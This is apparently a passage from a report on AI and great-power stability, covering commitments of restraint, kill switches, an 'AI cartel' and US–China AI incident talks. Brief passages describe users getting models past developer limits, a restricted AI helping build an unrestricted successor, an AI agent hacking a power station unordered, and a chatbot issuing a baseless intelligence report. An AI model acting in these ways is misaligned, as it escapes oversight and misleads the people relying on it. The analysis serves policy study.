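The rising state need not share any technology if its rival can trust a promise. In the strait example, even if the declining state received all of this year's tolls, it would still be 0.1 short of what it needs to stay at peace, so a credible guarantee of 0.1 from next year's tolls would make peace possible.

The rising state will be tempted to break the promise next year, because it would then keep 1 instead of 0.9. A penalty worth at least 0.1 would remove that incentive, but it is hard to arrange one for a state that may by then be much stronger than everyone else.

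In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. They doubt that AI would give any state such power. But a rival might attack because it believed otherwise, so they think reassuring rivals could be in the United States' interest.

In their model, a leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The rival decides whether to attack before the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. If it doesn't attack, the leader gains that advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate the rival. Suppose the leader has promised not to, and would forfeit 12 by breaking that promise. If domination is worth 10 to an aggressive leader, even that leader keeps the promise, because breaking it brings 10 − 12 = −2 and keeping it brings 0.

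Now suppose that the leader instead spends 12 in advance to prove its good intentions and cannot get it back. Breaking the promise still brings −2, but keeping it brings −12, so an aggressive leader breaks it. The promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. With a large enough penalty, the rival can rely on the promise without knowing whether the leader is restrained or aggressive.

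Patell and Guest sort the costs by when the leader pays them.

| Cost | When the leader pays | Example | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and other states would punish it for breaking | An all-powerful state may not care what others think |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI models follow rules | An aggressive leader would pay too |
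| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds | The deposit may be too small |

All of these measures have two problems. A penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial for a country that AI had made many times richer. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office or current ones are tempted by power. For example, a Chinese government that trusted one American president would also have to trust the next.

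#### Measures available now

Patell and Guest propose using several weak measures together. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter, because an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no members of the armed forces and end within a week. A 2014 bill on war powers would not have covered such an attack, since it applied only to combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week.

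Some of these measures could backfire. For example, if the Pentagon relaxed its secrecy rules for weapons developed with AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were about to arrive.

A more ambitious option is to make domination impossible by building AI that lacks the dangerous abilities or refuses to use them. But users still find ways to make models do things their developers tried to prevent. A rival would have to check the models it knew about and make sure that no secret ones existed. Even a restricted AI could do harmless-looking research that leads to a new weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction.

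#### Deposits, locks and kill switches

Patell and Guest also consider three measures that they call speculative. One is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive America might take them back by force, but it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time, which is harder. Trump's ban on building data centres abroad would rule out the plan. Iran's attacks on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf suggest that an unrelated war could also destroy the chips.

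Another possibility is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. It would need sensors to detect the attack, but the owner could fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and the enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would argue for the conditions it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler lock, such as one that disables a missile over the rival's territory, would be harder to fool because it depends only on the missile's location.

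The third measure is a switch that automatically cuts the power to a country's own military data centres if that country strikes first. A rival able to fake evidence of a first strike could disarm the country without using force. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and far from obvious that it should.

#### When a partial promise is enough

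They expect restraint to be hardest when a rival is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage and that America wants to use it. Real governments are less certain, so making a rival even somewhat less afraid may prevent a war.

In the earlier example of a preventive attack, a government saw a 30% chance that its rival, the United States, would get AGI and abuse it. The government expected an attack to save 9% of what it valued, enough to outweigh a 5% risk of a ruinous nuclear war. If American promises cut the 30% to 15%, it would expect an attack to save only 4.5%, too little to outweigh that risk. It would then hold back, even though it still did not trust the United States.

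The promise also only has to be believable for as long as the rival expects to stay behind, which may be five years or less. A temporary promise helps most with a rival that is behind but improving, and least with one that expects America's lead to keep growing.

### Making an attack less attractive

Promises are meant to reduce a rival's fear, but there are other ways to stop it from attacking. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, groups ways of preventing an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by protecting the target well, hiding it or making it easy to replace. Punishment means threatening the attacker with retaliation. Reassurance means making peace more attractive, for instance through openness about AI projects or agreements to share technology.

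Of reassurance, denial and punishment, only reassurance addresses the attacker's fear. In the example above, denial would lower the attacker's 50% chance of success. Halving that chance would also cut the saving to 4.5%, even if the attacker was as frightened as before. Punishment would raise the attacker's expected loss, but it works poorly against secret sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

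The methods can interfere with each other. Hiding data centres makes them harder to hit, but it also reduces the openness that Kreps hopes will calm rivals. Visible protection, such as thick concrete or spare power supplies, avoids some of this conflict.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies heavily on this kind of resilience. It draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If the United States could survive coming second, its leaders would have less reason to gamble on a race or an attack.

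Unlike promises of restraint, the strategy does not depend on a rival's trust or on inspections. It could also be useful if AGI is decades away, since data centres need protection from hackers and power cuts anyway. But it provides no doctrine for using AI weapons in a crisis, and it does not help a rival that fears American domination. China might be more alarmed by an America that was both ahead in AI and hard to hurt. The strategy would be more stabilising if China adopted it too, because each country would then have less reason to fear the other's lead.

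### A cartel instead of a treaty

A traditional arms-control treaty could directly limit the shift in power by capping what each side builds. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, think that AI falls into a "dead zone" where such treaties don't work. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that inspectors can recognise, so they can count centrifuges without learning how the country's banks or hospitals work. AI often works the same way in military and civilian use, so inspectors who saw enough to catch a cheat would also see secrets that no state would reveal.

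Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI recognisable instead of limiting it. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would agree on marks that distinguish military from civilian AI. These could include watermarks that outsiders can verify, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Warships are a loose parallel, since they carry outward marks of their nationality and other crews can tell them from cargo ships without going aboard.

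The cartel would not need every country to join. Companies could profit from membership if governments paid more for approved products, shut non-members out of valuable markets or helped pay the cost of following the rules. The volume's editors say this turns a technically intractable problem into a politically challenging one.

Marks identifying military AI systems would mainly reduce misjudgement. If China could recognise American military systems, it would have less reason to treat new chatbots as weapons. Agreed safety procedures would also fill some gaps in doctrine. But power would continue to shift, and the marks would make that shift easier to see, which can make an attack more likely if the shift is large.

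The marks would be hardest to enforce where they mattered most, because a state that wanted to hide a weapon could leave it unmarked. The missing mark would then falsely reassure its rivals. A cartel would also have to decide when a commercial model becomes military. American forces used Claude to rank targets in Iran, and the cartel could say it became military when Anthropic trained it, when the Pentagon bought it or when an officer used it to choose a target. Countries outside the cartel might see it as a club that protects its members' lead, and they would be partly right if membership controlled access to the best markets and models.

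### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The United States and China have begun more modestly, agreeing during President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The US government calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

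Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had already led a first round of talks in September, according to UDN, a Taiwanese news site. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

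Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military operations that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. In its account, China said only that AI must remain under human control. Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details. UDN reported that officials would hold the next formal round on 27 November.

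The agreement on military AI goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it leaves open the main question, raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, of whether one person could approve a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike. By American accounts, people approved every strike in Iran, including those that hit the school in Minab, so the agreement would probably have changed nothing there. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

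None of this deals with the expected shift in power. The two governments were talking about AI accidents while they competed over who would have the best AI. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls on chips were not on the agenda in September, according to Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026). Washington tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

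#### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel is meant to prevent misjudgement. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power station, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who calls the channel "a step in the right direction" but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

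Experts also disagree about what should trigger a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold could produce hundreds of reports a year and make the important one easy to miss, while a high threshold might mean the first report comes only after people have died.

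Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. A hotline between two governments is useless until one of them knows about an incident, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the intrusion into Medicare's website. Huxiu says the two sides have not settled who decides whether an incident threatens national security.

Huxiu also retells a CNN report of a mistake that a hotline would not have caught in time. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship's voyage. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and a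 Chinese spokesman said he did not know about the matter.

If the account is accurate, American officers were unlikely to call Beijing before the raid, because they believed the report and wanted to surprise the ship. A rule requiring someone to check the original evidence first would have helped more than a hotline. A hotline could have been useful an hour later, when Washington had to explain why its soldiers were on a Chinese ship.

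### Would anyone answer?

Recent history supports the sceptics. China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. While the hotline was suspended, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and the Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023, but they used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

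In both cases, the tension that made talking useful also gave China a reason to refuse. A government can show anger by not answering, and cutting a hotline is less dangerous than moving warships. Officials may also stay silent because they have no instructions yet, or because anything they say could reveal what their side knows. An AI incident would make them more reluctant to talk, since a truthful explanation might reveal what a secret model can do. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods but will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

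Hotlines have sometimes worked in a crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were only going to help the ship. Both superpowers wanted to stay out of the war, and Moscow could easily check the short message against what the aircraft did next. An assurance about an AI agent inside a computer network would be much harder to check.

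Regular contact between Washington and Beijing might make silence in a crisis less likely. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before the crisis comes. Officials who had reported small incidents to each other every month would at least know whom to call and what a normal report looked like. A new working group of American and Chinese defence officials on crisis communication first met on 2 and 3 November, though the American side gave no details of any agreement.

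Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between America and China allow. America is ahead, he says, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in the talks as a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
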